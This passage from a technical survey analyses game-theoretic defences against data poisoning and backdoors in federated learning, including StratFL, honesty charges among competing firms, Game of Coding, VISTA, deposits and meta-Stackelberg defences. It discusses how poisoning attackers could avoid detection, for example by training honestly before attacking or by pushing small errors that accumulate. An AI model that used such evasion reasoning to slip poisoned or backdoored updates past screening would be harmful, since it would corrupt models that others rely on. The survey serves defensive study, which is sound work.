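The warning about substitutes still applies to poisoning. A client that maximises the global model's average loss may only make the model badly wrong on a few inputs, or less confident in predictions that are still right. A defence that performs well against such a client may therefore not have been tested against the attack that causes the most errors.

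### An attacker that tries to stay hidden

*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) models an attacker that controls some of the clients and tries to maximise the global model's average loss while avoiding detection. It can poison in some rounds and behave honestly in others. In each round it chooses a number a between 0 and 1 for each of its clients, and the client takes the step (1 − 2a)g, where g is the honest training step. The client is honest at a = 0, returns the model unchanged at a = 0.5, and reverses the honest step at a = 1.

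The server chooses a weight s_k for each client's model. It has a private set of labelled examples, D_S, and the attacker has its own set, D_A. With L for the global model's average loss and C for the set of compromised clients, the objectives are

$$\text{server:}\quad \min_s\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(s,a;D_S)\bigr]$$

$$\text{attacker:}\quad \max_a\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(s,a;D_A)\bigr]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k\in C}(1-s_k)\Bigr]$$

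The second term in the attacker's objective represents detection. A low weight means that the server distrusts the client, and λ sets how much this matters to the attacker.

This term makes the game non-zero-sum, but it depends only on the server's weights. If the attacker controls two clients that each have a weight of 0.1, the term equals 1.8λ whether they poison or behave honestly in that round. It therefore doesn't affect the attacker's best response to a given set of weights, which is to do as much damage as possible. If the two sets of examples are similar enough to give the same loss, the game is strategically zero-sum with a multiple of 1, and when the players choose simultaneously, it has the same equilibria as a game in which the attacker doesn't care about detection.

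Detection matters only if the attacker expects its current behaviour to change the server's weights. Twarakavi and Nadendla's algorithm provides for this by letting the attacker move first and forecast the response. Neither player sees the other's choice, so each forms beliefs from the losses it can measure:

- The server checks whether each client's model has a lower loss on D_S than the previous global model. If a client repeatedly fails to improve the model, the server should come to regard it as compromised.
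- The attacker compares the loss of each of its clients' models on D_A with that of the global model, and estimates a probability q_k that the server is using the client.

Both players convert the difference in loss into a number between 0 and 1 with a smooth S-shaped function and average it over the last five rounds. The attacker then replaces s_k in the detection term with this average, q_k. Since q_k falls when the client's own model gets worse, the attacker now has a reason to hold back. The effect is limited because the S-shaped function has a slope of at most 1/4 and each round counts for a fifth of the average. If the global model's loss stays the same, raising a client's loss by one unit in one round lowers q_k by at most 0.05. Whether this restrains the attacker depends on λ and on how much the same change damages the global model.

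The formula for the server's belief appears to be backwards. Suppose the previous global model had a loss of 1, one client returns a model with a loss of 0.6, and another returns one with a loss of 1.5. The formula gives the helpful client a 60% probability of being compromised and the harmful one 38%. The accompanying explanation gives the correct direction, and the good results suggest that the experiments used it too.

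### What the StratFL experiments test

Ten clients trained a model for 50 rounds, with between one and nine of them compromised. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, all the methods stayed near 99% accuracy with up to four compromised clients. With five, the median and the trimmed mean fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing. StratFL stayed above 99% with seven, declined with eight and fell to 10% with nine. On CIFAR10, every method lost accuracy as the number of compromised clients grew, and StratFL lost the least with up to five. Twarakavi and Nadendla report that StratFL improved on the other methods by 10% overall.

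The comparison with FLTrust, which uses clean data on the server, is less clear. The StratFL paper reports that FLTrust does better than StratFL when a large majority of clients are compromised, but also that StratFL leads at every level of compromise on CIFAR10. It dismisses FLTrust's advantage because FLTrust relies on training at the server, which the paper describes as an unreasonable assumption in most deployments. StratFL's server does not train, but it also depends on trustworthy data because it uses 1,000 labelled examples to evaluate the clients' models.

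The server identified the compromised clients within about ten rounds at every level. This is a good result for the defence, but it raises doubts about how well the attacker was hiding. Every compromised client starts with a = 0.5, so by the formula it returns the global model unchanged. An unchanged model cannot show the improvement that the server looks for, which makes the client suspicious from the start. A patient attacker would train honestly for many rounds before attacking, and the reported results do not show how StratFL performs against that strategy.

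All the experiments also set λ to 1. Without a comparison with λ = 0, they cannot show whether wanting to stay hidden changed the attacker's behaviour or whether StratFL would have done just as well against an attacker that only wanted to cause damage.

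## Attackers who lose when the shared model fails

The only reason for StratFL's attacker to hold back was that the server might stop using its updates. Other attackers lose something of their own when training fails. A company may rely on the model it sabotages, a paid contributor gets nothing for rejected work, and a client may forfeit a deposit. But these losses deter an attacker only if the attack could cause them.

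### Competitors who train together

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that train a model together but compete for the same customers, such as online shops that share a recommendation system. Each shop gains when its own recommendations are good and also when its rivals' are bad.

The simplest version of the game lasts one round. N firms want to know an unknown average, and each has its own sample of measurements. Every firm is supposed to send its sample mean to the server, which averages the messages and returns the result. A firm can lie by adding random noise to its message, which for moderate amounts of noise has the same effect as hiding part of its data. If E_i is the expected squared error of firm i's final estimate, the firm's payoff is

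$$R_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}E_j-\lambda_i E_i$$

The weight λ_i expresses how much the firm cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors. Adding up all the payoffs gives

$$\sum_i R_i=\sum_i(1-\lambda_i)\,E_i$$

If every firm's weight is 1, the game is zero-sum. If the weights are above 1, larger errors lower the total payoff, so the firms can all lose.

Even a firm with a large λ has no reason to send honest messages. The firm knows what noise it added, so it can subtract its own contribution from the average that the server returns. Its lie leaves its own error unchanged and increases everyone else's.

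The other firms can protect themselves by relying more on their own data. Let s be the squared error of a firm's own sample mean. If every firm adds noise with variance A², each does best to give its own mean an extra weight of A²/(Ns + A²), with the rest going to the shared average, and each ends up with an error of

$$E=s\,\frac{s+A^2}{Ns+A^2}$$

If ten firms with s = 1 are honest, each has an error of 0.1. The error rises to 0.55 when A² is 10 and to 0.92 when it is 100, which is hardly better than the error of 1 that a firm would have on its own. Dorner and colleagues prove that without a limit on the noise, the game has no equilibrium in which every firm's noise is finite. If the noise is finite, the shared average is still worth some weight, and a firm can increase its payoff by adding more noise as long as a rival gives the average any weight.

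A game between two firms shows the structure. Let both have λ = 2 and s = 1, and suppose that each can be honest or add noise with variance 2. Each then combines its data with the shared average in the best way, given the other's noise. The payoffs, with the first firm's first, are:

| | Honest | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, −0.25 |
| **Lie** | −0.25, −1 | −0.75, −0.75 |

Lying raises a firm's payoff by 0.25 whatever the other firm does, and lowers the other firm's payoff by 0.5. Both firms therefore lie, and both end up worse off than if both had been honest. The four hospitals that distorted their updates to protect their data were in the same position, except that they harmed others only as a side effect.

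With λ = 1, the game is zero-sum, and both firms' payoffs would be 0 whether both lied or both were honest. If both lied, each firm's error would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, but this would not lower either payoff because each firm's loss would be offset by its rival's.

### Charging for deviations

Dorner and colleagues propose a charge based on how far a firm's message m_i is from the average message m̄:

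$$p_i=C\,\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2-\frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_j-\bar m\rVert^2$$

The second term distributes each firm's charge equally among the others, so the payments always add up to zero.

To see how large C must be, suppose that a firm adds noise with variance α²:

1. One Nth of the noise reaches the average. This increases each rival's squared error, and therefore the firm's payoff, by at most α²/N².
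2. The firm's message moves away from the average by the remaining share of the noise, (N − 1)/N. Its charge rises by C(N − 1)²α²/N².
3. The average also moves away from the rivals' messages, so they pay more too, and the firm receives an extra Cα²/N² from them.

Lying therefore lowers the firm's payoff if C is greater than 1/((N − 1)² − 1). With ten firms, C must exceed 1/80. With two firms, no value of C works because both messages are equally far from their average, so the charges cancel out regardless of which firm lied.

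The server does not need to know the true average or the weights λ_i. When C is above the minimum, it is an equilibrium for all firms to be honest, and their expected payments are zero. If the others take part honestly, a firm is also better off joining than working alone, provided that N is at least 3 and λ_i is greater than N/(N − 1)², which is about 0.12 for ten firms.

The charge requires firms to value money and model errors on a common scale. When firms cannot pay, Dorner and colleagues replace the charge with noise. The server returns a less accurate average to a firm whose message was far from the others, so a firm that lies risks making its own model less accurate.

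Dorner and colleagues found a loophole in this version while using a language model to try to formalise their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program. A firm that ignores the server's answer and uses only its own data cannot be hurt by the noise, so it can send arbitrarily bad messages and gain without limit from its rivals' errors. The corrected theorem therefore assumes that every firm gives the server's answer some minimum weight, which shrinks as C grows but is never zero.

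Dorner and colleagues prove that similar charges can make the noise as small as the server wants when training runs over many rounds. The proof assumes bowl-shaped losses and firms that fix their noise levels in advance. They also ran experiments with neural networks, where these assumptions do not hold. One experiment used handwriting from about 3,600 people, each treated as a client. Three random clients contributed to each of 10,650 training steps, and a third of all clients added noise. The payoff for the clients that added noise was the final model's error minus their net payments, so apart from the payments, they gained from making the model less accurate.

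When C was large enough, these clients did best with almost no noise. The strongest noise reported for the handwriting task raised the model's loss by 0.042, and C = 0.00005 was enough to make that noise unprofitable. Even with C four times as large, 90% of the writers paid less than 0.006 in total during training when everyone was honest. On a second task, classifying the sentiment of tweets, noise did more damage and C had to be larger. At the highest C tested, a tenth of the honest clients paid more than 0.034. Replacing the average with a median did not remove the incentive to lie, because clients could do as much damage by adding more noise.

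The expected payment of zero depends on all firms drawing their data from the same source. In the heart-disease federation, the small Swiss hospital sent unusual updates, so it would probably pay more than it received even if it were honest. Dorner and colleagues warn that such clients may stay away, although their data can be especially valuable. They do not show that the charge prevents collusion. A large enough group could pull the average towards its own false messages, which would reduce its members' charges.

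### Rewards for accepted work

The charge measures honesty against the average message, so it works only if most firms are honest. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024) asked in *Game of Coding* what a server can do without an honest majority if attackers want to be paid.

Suppose a program on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, needs the market price of an asset. It cannot look up the price itself, so it pays outside workers to report it. An attacker that controls one of the workers wants the program to use a false price, perhaps because it can trade on the error. But if the reports disagree too much, the program rejects them all, and the attacker gets no reward and has no false price to exploit.

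The basic model has two workers, one honest and one controlled by the attacker, and the server does not know which is which. The honest report differs from the true value by at most Δ. The attacker knows the true value and can add any random error to it. The server accepts the reports if they are at most ηΔ apart, and then uses their average. Two honest reports can differ by as much as 2Δ, so the server considers only η ≥ 2.

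Let P be the probability that the server accepts the reports, and E the expected squared error of the estimates it accepts. The model allows any payoffs in which both players prefer a higher P, the attacker prefers a higher E and the server a lower one. One example in the paper, with Δ = 1, is

$$A=\ln E+\tfrac34\ln P,\qquad D=25P-E$$

where A is the attacker's payoff and D the server's. The server publishes its threshold first, as part of the program's code, and the attacker then chooses its errors.

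Finding the equilibrium looks hard because the attacker can choose any probability distribution of errors. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues reduce the problem to a search over two numbers:

1. For each threshold η and each probability P, calculate the largest error E that the attacker can cause while the server still accepts with at least that probability. This does not depend on the payoffs.
2. For each η, find the P that gives the attacker the highest payoff. If several are equally good, assume the one that is worst for the server.
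3. Choose the η that gives the server the highest payoff, given the attacker's response.

If the honest worker's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, their formula for the first step can be rearranged as

$$E=\frac{(\eta+2)^2}{4}-\frac{3}{2}(\eta+2)P+\frac{7}{3}P^2$$

(At thresholds below 8/3, this holds only if P is not too large. The formula is an approximation that improves as the range of possible true values widens relative to Δ.) The attacker achieves this error by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, η + 1 − 2P, with equal probability. A larger amount does more damage but makes rejection more likely.

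In the example, the attacker does best when P is about 0.092(η + 2), which makes E about 0.132(η + 2)². The server's payoff is then 2.31(η + 2) − 0.132(η + 2)², which is highest when η is about 6.75:

| Threshold η | Probability of acceptance | Squared error | Server's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 2.10 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| 6.75 | 0.81 | 10.07 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 13.15 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

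The strictest threshold rejects every pair of reports that two honest workers could not have sent. The attacker responds by sending reports that risk rejection, and the server gets an estimate only 37% of the time. Raising the threshold from 2 to 6.75 increases both players' payoffs, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

The server gets the extra estimates by accepting lower accuracy. At the equilibrium, the typical error is about 3.2Δ, although the honest worker's report is never off by more than Δ. The server benefits from this trade-off only because it values an accepted estimate at 25. If that value were below about 11, the server would choose the strictest threshold.

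### Why no honest majority is needed

With one honest worker and one attacker, the server cannot tell which report to trust. Classical error correction cannot help because it needs more honest workers than dishonest ones. An attacker that only wanted to stop the server could make it reject every pair of reports by sending absurd values.

The attacker in the example never does this because its payoff includes ln P, which falls towards minus infinity as P approaches zero, so a complete shutdown would be infinitely bad for it. In another example in the paper, the server's payoff is P − E and the attacker's is ln E + ¼ ln(P + 0.3), which stays finite when the server rejects everything. The server then uses the strictest threshold, and the probability of acceptance falls to zero. Estimation therefore remains possible without an honest majority only if both players value acceptance enough.

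The payoffs also reward some attacks that rarely succeed. Maximising ln E + ¾ ln P is the same as maximising E × P^0.75. The average damage per task, counting rejected tasks as zero, is E × P. Compared with that average, the exponent of 0.75 gives more weight to large errors that the server seldom accepts.

In a third example, the attacker's payoff is ln E + ¼ ln P and the server's is P/√E. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues report an equilibrium at a threshold of η = 3.75, with P = 0.214 and E = 6.52. But by the formula above, the attacker's best P and the resulting √E are both proportional to η + 2, so the server's payoff is about 0.084 at every threshold they considered. The reported optimum probably results from rounding.

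Later work on the same model found that the attacker gains nothing by registering more workers under false names, and developed a way to choose the threshold when the server does not know the attacker's payoff. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026), a tutorial on the subject, compares the approach with other ways of checking outsourced work. A worker could supply a cryptographic proof that its result is correct, but producing the proof can take more computing than the task itself. The server could instead accept every result unless someone challenges it, but it may have to wait days for challenges. Both methods are also harder to apply to approximate calculations, including much of machine learning, where two honest workers may get slightly different results.

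### From single numbers to training

A training step produces a list of numbers. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) extends the solution from single numbers to lists of any length. The server measures the straight-line distance between the two reports. The attacker's best error has a random direction and a size that is either fixed or, in some cases, chosen at random from two values.

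For lists of two numbers, they use the same payoff for the server and raise the attacker's weight on acceptance from 0.75 to 0.85. The server's best threshold is then 5. Compared with a threshold of 2, the probability of acceptance rises from 0.46 to 0.80 and the squared error from 1.56 to 5.54. Both players gain from the looser threshold, with the server's payoff rising from 9.82 to 14.40 and the attacker's from −0.22 to 1.52. The attacker would prefer a threshold of 8, which would raise its payoff to 2.54 but reduce the server's to 10.25.

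*VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a whole training run. In each round, the workers calculate and report the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next change to the model. If any two reports are too far apart, the server leaves the model unchanged for that round.

The best threshold changes during training. Early on, the gradient is large and an attacker's error matters less, so the server does better to accept most rounds and make fast progress. Near the end, the gradient is small and the same error could overwhelm it. The VISTA algorithm therefore chooses the threshold so that the expected squared error is a constant multiple of the squared size of the gradient, and lowers it as training proceeds. The threshold cannot go below 2, so once it reaches that limit, the algorithm reduces the size of the training steps instead. The server must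 set the threshold before it receives the new gradient, so it estimates the gradient's size from earlier rounds.

In a test on a function of three variables, a fixed threshold of 60 gave quick progress that soon stalled. A threshold of 10 was slower but eventually reached a better result, and VISTA did better than every fixed threshold throughout. The pattern was similar for a small network trained on handwritten digits and for one with 11 million parameters trained on CIFAR10 photographs. These tests compare losses on the training data, and most involve just one honest worker and one attacker.

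Akbari Nodehi and colleagues also prove that after T rounds, the smallest expected squared gradient is at most of order ln T/√T, the same rate as ordinary training. The proof assumes that the server knows the true size of the gradient. The rate omits a constant factor, which is inversely proportional to the lowest probability that the server accepts a round. If the server accepts one round in ten, the bound is ten times as large as if it accepted every round, and reaching the same guarantee takes roughly a hundred times as many rounds.

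A more important assumption is that the attacker considers only the current round. Such an attacker chooses errors that are equally likely to point in opposite directions, so they cancel out over time. An attacker who planned ahead could push the model slightly in the same direction every round. Each report might be close enough to the honest one to earn the reward, but the errors would accumulate. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues leave this kind of attacker to future work.

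### Why this is not ordinary federated learning

All the workers in the game of coding perform the same calculation, so a large disagreement means that someone has lied. Clients in federated learning train on different data, so even honest updates can be far apart. To accept them, the server would need a large Δ, which would also let attackers cause larger errors. For a given threshold and probability of acceptance, the squared error is proportional to Δ², so a Δ ten times as large makes it a hundred times as large.

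In the game of coding, the server rejects all the reports if any two disagree too much, so a single saboteur can block every round. A federated server that uses a median or a trimmed mean can continue without the suspicious update, as long as a majority of participants are honest. The game of coding can work without an honest majority, provided the attackers want their reward.

Finally, the workers' stake is their pay. They may have no use for the trained model, whereas a hospital may join a federation mainly to get the model. A federated server can also pay for good updates, but it then needs another way to recognise them.

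### How large a deposit must be

Suppose the server tests every update on private labelled data, as StratFL's server does. It pays the client w if the update passes and takes a deposit F if the update fails. Honest training costs the client e and produces an update that passes with probability h. Poisoning costs the client a and produces an update that passes with probability q.

If clients care only about payments and costs, their only reason to poison is to save effort. With the invented values w = 1, e = 0.5, a = 0.2, h = 0.95 and q = 0.1, and no deposit, an honest client earns 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and a poisoner loses 0.1, so payment alone makes poisoning irrational. But this result has little bearing on sabotage, because these clients gain nothing from damaging the model.

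Now let a client gain G from outside the system whenever a poisoned update passes. G might be a competitor's extra profit or the value of a backdoor. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{honest:}\quad hw-(1-h)F-e$$

$$\text{poison:}\quad q(w+G)-(1-q)F-a$$

Honesty is at least as good as poisoning if

$$F\;\ge\;\frac{qG+e-a}{h-q}-w$$

With G = 20 and the other values as before, the necessary deposit depends strongly on how well the test works:

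| Chance that a poisoned update passes | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 21.9 |
| 0.9 | 365 |

As q approaches h, the required deposit grows without limit. If the server tests only accuracy, a backdoored update passes about as often as an honest one, so no deposit will deter the attacker.

A large deposit also hurts honest clients, who lose it 5% of the time in this example. At a deposit of 21.9, their expected loss from failed tests is about 1.1, more than the payment of 1, so they would leave. To keep them while still deterring poisoners, the server has to pay each of them at least e + (1 − h)(w + F) per round, which is about 1.6 when q is 0.5 and 18.8 when q is 0.9. The second figure is almost as much as an attacker would gain from a successful attack.

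Dorner and colleagues' charge grows with the size of the lie, unlike a fixed deposit, so it discourages small lies as well as large ones. The server also does not have to estimate G. This works because they specify in their model exactly how a rival's error benefits a firm. A server that knows little about its clients' outside interests cannot calculate either the deposit or the charge with confidence.

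### Shared damage and shared failure

An attacker that uses the model suffers some of the damage it causes. Whether this changes the conflict depends on how the attacker's loss relates to the server's.

Suppose an attack causes damage d to the server, and the attacker gains gd from this but loses kd through its own use of the model. The attacker's payoff is (g − k)d, and the server's is −d. If g is larger than k, the attacker's payoff is a positive multiple of the server's loss, so the game is strategically zero-sum. The attacker still prefers the most damaging attack, although it gains less from it than it would without a stake in the model. If k is larger than g, the attacker wants to reduce the damage and is no longer an adversary. A stake proportional to the damage therefore never makes the attacker prefer a moderate attack.

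The attacker's stake in the model can still deter an attack that is costly to carry out. In the two-by-two cost game, attacking cost 0.4 and a success was worth 1. If a success is worth only 0.6 because the attacker also uses the model, it attacks only when the chance of success is above 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. Raising the cost of attack from 0.4 to about 0.67 would have the same effect.

The conflict changes more deeply when there is a point at which the model becomes useless to everyone. Suppose that the server can screen updates strictly or lightly, and the attacker can poison mildly or heavily. Strict screening costs the server 2. The damage from mild poisoning is 1 under strict screening and 2 under light screening, while heavy poisoning does 3 under strict screening and 10 under light screening. If the attacker gains whatever damage it does, the payoffs, with the server's first, are:

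| | Mild poisoning | Heavy poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict screening** | −3, 1 | −5, 3 |
| **Light screening** | −2, 2 | −10, 10 |

This game is strategically zero-sum because its payoffs add up to minus the utility lost to screening. The attacker always does better by poisoning heavily, so the server screens strictly.

But heavy poisoning under light screening ruins the model. If the attacker also needs the model, its payoff in that cell might be −5 instead of 10:

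| | Mild poisoning | Heavy poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict screening** | −3, 1 | −5, 3 |
| **Light screening** | −2, 2 | −10, **−5** |

The attacker now poisons heavily only if it expects strict screening, because heavy poisoning under light screening would make the shared model collapse. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises: strict screening with heavy poisoning, as before, and light screening with mild poisoning.

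A smaller stake would not have this effect. If the attacker's payoff from a collapse is above 4, the game still passes the test for being strategically zero-sum. Below 4, it fails because each player gains more from its tougher action when the other is also tough. The second equilibrium appears when the payoff falls to 2, the amount the attacker can get from mild poisoning.

The server prefers the equilibrium with light screening and mild poisoning, where it loses 2 instead of 5, while the attacker prefers the one with strict screening and heavy poisoning, where it gains 3 instead of 2. Both want to avoid a collapse, but the model can still collapse if the server screens lightly because it expects mild poisoning and the attacker poisons heavily because it expects strict screening.

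## Computing an equilibrium and choosing among several

After writing down a game such as the one with strict and light screening, the operator has to solve it. If the game has several equilibria, the operator must also work out which one the attacker expects. Both tasks are easier in a zero-sum game, but the computational advantage shrinks when the players choose neural networks instead of rows and columns in a table.

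### Solving a table

For a finite zero-sum game, the linear program's computing time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the table. In other games, each player's probabilities have to make the other player indifferent among the actions it uses. A solver therefore has to identify which actions both players use before it can find the probabilities by solving linear equations and inequalities. But a player with 20 actions has about a million possible sets of actions, so a game with 20 attacks and 20 defences has about 1.1 trillion pairs of sets.

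There are better methods than checking every pair, but none is known to be fast for every game. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for three players. Chen, Deng and Teng, in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2009), proved the same for two players.

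PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding one may be hard. The standard example is a huge network of one-way links, where each point has at most one link in and one link out, so the links form separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path. The given path must have an end, but it may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a method that always avoids following it. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and a fast method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

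These results concern the worst case in large payoff tables. Most of the attack-and-defence games described so far have only a few actions for each player, so a computer can check every combination. Strategically zero-sum games avoid the difficulty at any size, because a linear program can solve the equivalent zero-sum game.

### When the actions are neural networks

An attacker in federated learning can send any list of numbers as its update, and a defence may be a neural network. There are too many possible choices to list in a payoff table, so researchers usually have both players improve their strategies in small steps, each following the gradient of its own payoff.

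Computing an equilibrium can be hard even in a zero-sum game. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2021) considers games where one player minimises and the other maximises the same smooth function, which may have many peaks and valleys. It proves that finding even an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete when constraints link the two players' choices, and that a method that can only measure the function's value and slope at chosen points may need exponentially many measurements. A single player minimising such a function can find a nearly flat point much faster.

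A zero-sum game still has one computational advantage, which is clearest when one player moves first. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, studied an attacker that adds poisoned examples to a training set in one place, outside federated learning. The attacker moves first by choosing the poisoned data x, and the defender responds by training a model with parameters w. The defender minimises f, the loss on all the training data, including the poisoned examples. The attacker maximises ℓ, the loss on separate clean data, so the game is non-zero-sum. To improve its attack, the attacker needs the slope

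$$\frac{d\ell}{dx}=\nabla_x\ell-\nabla_{xw}f\,(\nabla_{ww}f)^{-1}\,\nabla_w\ell$$

The first term is the direct effect of x on the attacker's loss. The second is the effect of x through the defender's response, and computing it requires second derivatives of f. For a model with a million parameters, the matrix of second derivatives has a trillion entries, but Lu and colleagues use a method that avoids constructing the full matrix.

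In a zero-sum version, ℓ and f are the same function. The trained model minimises f, so the slope of ℓ with respect to w is zero and the second term vanishes. The attacker can then ignore the defender's response when it calculates its next step.

But this easier problem may be the wrong one to solve. Suppose the defender estimates an average from nine honest values of 0 and one poisoned value of 10. It minimises the mean squared error by choosing 1, which gives a training loss of 9. The poisoned value contributes 8.1 of this and the honest values 0.9. An attacker that maximises the training loss is therefore rewarded mostly for sending data that the model fits badly, even though a poor fit to poisoned data does not harm the defender.

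In Lu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the poisoned examples amounted to 3% of the training set:

| Model | Accuracy without attack | After zero-sum attack | After non-zero-sum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 89.80% | 89.56% |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 98.07% | 96.54% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 99.55% | 98.02% |

The zero-sum attack worked on logistic regression but slightly improved both neural networks. The non-zero-sum attack took somewhat longer to compute, for example 75 hours compared with 63 for the convolutional network. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the payoffs, because the zero-sum attack was designed for simpler models and creates poisoned examples one at a time, while the non-zero-sum attack trains a network to produce them in batches. An older method for the non-zero-sum problem, which also works one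 example at a time, took 2,153 hours on the convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by only 0.09 points.

### Two stable outcomes

The harder problem for an operator may be that a non-zero-sum game has several solutions. Suppose that a server decides whether to open a round of training, while a client decides whether to prepare honest data or an attack. With the server's payoff first, let the payoffs be:

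| | Honest | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **Closed** | 0, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the server opens training, the client does better by being honest, because it values the resulting model at more than the attack. If the server stays closed, the honest client has wasted 0.5 on preparing its data. Open training with an honest client is therefore an equilibrium, but so is closed training with a client that would have attacked. Both players get 3 in one and 0 in the other. (In a third equilibrium, the server opens with probability 1/3 and the client is honest with probability 1/4, which gives them 0 and about 0.67.)

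Unlike in a zero-sum game, the equilibria differ in value, and the players cannot safely choose strategies from different equilibria. For example, if the server opens and the client attacks, the server loses 1.

If both players play safe, they end up in the worse equilibrium. The server can guarantee itself 0 by staying closed, but it might lose 1 by opening. The client can guarantee itself 0 by preparing an attack, but it might lose 0.5 by being honest. A little trust on both sides would be enough to reach the better equilibrium, since the server should open if it thinks the client is honest with probability above 1/4, and the client should be honest if it thinks the server will open with probability above 1/3.

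Both players prefer the same equilibrium, so a credible announcement by either would lead them to choose it. In the game between strict and light screening, the players prefer different equilibria, so whichever can commit first gets the one it prefers.

In a large game, even finding out whether a good equilibrium exists can be impractical. Gilboa and Zemel, in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (1989), proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some Nash equilibrium gives a player at least a chosen payoff, which means that no known method can decide this quickly for every game.

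### Committing to a defence

A server that can commit first often has an easier problem. *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) shows how to find the best commitment in a two-player game written as a payoff table by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. Each program finds the probabilities that give the leader the highest payoff while making that action a best response for the follower. The leader then chooses the solution with the highest payoff.

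In the two-by-two cost game, this requires solving two programs. The defender loses 0.467 with the best commitment that leaves the attacker willing to attack, but only about 0.067 with the best one that deters the attack. The second commitment is to defend slightly more than two thirds of the time, the same commitment that halved the client's loss in the privacy game.

*Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that being able to commit to probabilities does not hurt the leader in a two-player game. If the follower settles ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players, so the guarantee may not hold for a server that faces several independent attackers. The guarantee also requires a commitment to probabilities, since a server that had to announce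 one fixed aggregation rule did worse in the first example.

What the attacker can observe is just as important:

| The attacker observes | Defender's best policy | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Defend 2/3 of the time | 0.133 |
| The probability of defence | Defend slightly more than 2/3 of the time | 0.067 |
| Whether the defence is on | Always defend | 0.1 |

The attacker must know the probability that the defender defends, but must not see the result of each random draw. If it could see the draws, it would attack whenever the defence was off, and a defender that defended two thirds of the time would lose about 0.333.

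A server can publish a fixed rule in its code, as it does with the acceptance threshold in the game of coding. The probability of defending a round is harder to demonstrate, especially if clients see only the global model. Suppose an attacker could tell afterwards which rounds were defended and estimated the probability from 30 rounds. If the true rate were 67%, the attacker would see fewer than 20 defended rounds about 40% of the time and wrongly conclude that attacking is worthwhile. At a true rate of 80%, this would happen less than 3% of the time, and the defender would lose 0.08 as long as the attacker stayed away. A safety margin therefore gives up some, but not all, of the benefit of commitment.

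### Preparing for several kinds of attacker

Suppose that one attacker in ten is a saboteur who ignores the cost and always attacks. If the defender cannot tell the attackers apart, it still does best to defend slightly more than two thirds of the time. It then loses about 0.067 against an ordinary attacker and 0.467 against a saboteur, or 0.107 on average. If it could recognise saboteurs and always defend against them, its average loss would fall to 0.09.

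Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment becomes NP-hard when the leader does not know the follower's type. The leader has to consider a response for every type at once, and ten types with two actions each give 1,024 combinations of responses.

The meta-Stackelberg defence replaces this exact calculation with machine learning and lets the server adapt once it meets a real attacker. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. The server moves first, and a single attacker controls all the malicious clients. The attacker's type specifies its aim, its method and details such as the backdoor pattern.

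The server's policy is a neural network. In each round, it takes part of the global model as input and outputs three numbers. The first limits the size of each update, and the second sets how many extreme values a trimmed mean discards. The third controls a method for removing backdoors from the finished model, such as limiting how strongly its neurons can respond. The attacker has its own policy for choosing malicious updates.

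The players also have separate rewards. The server wants the cleaned-up model to have a low average loss F on ordinary data. An attacker that poisons the model generally wants F to be high, so that part of the game is zero-sum. In Pan and colleagues' version, a backdoor attacker minimises

$$\lambda F+(1-\lambda)F_{\text{backdoor}}$$

where F_backdoor is low when marked inputs produce the class the attacker wants. If λ is above zero, this attacker shares the server's interest in accuracy.

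Before federated training begins, the server prepares its policy in a simulation:

1. It draws ten attack types at random from a list.
2. It adjusts a copy of its policy to each type.
3. It trains a simulated attacker of each type to respond to the adjusted copy.
4. It improves each copy against the trained attacker and moves the original policy towards the average of the copies.

The aim is a policy that the server can quickly adapt to whichever attacker turns up. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, τ for a record of training under attack, and J for the server's total reward, then the server looks for

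$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi,\tau}\Bigl[J\bigl(\theta+\eta\hat\nabla J(\tau),\,\phi_\xi^*,\,\xi\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here ξ is the attacker's type and φ* is that attacker's best response to the adapted policy. The term with η is the adaptation, a step in the direction estimated from the record to increase the server's reward. An ordinary Stackelberg solution with unknown types omits this step and keeps θ fixed. The server could instead update its beliefs about the type by Bayes' rule, but Pan and colleagues consider this intractable for neural networks.

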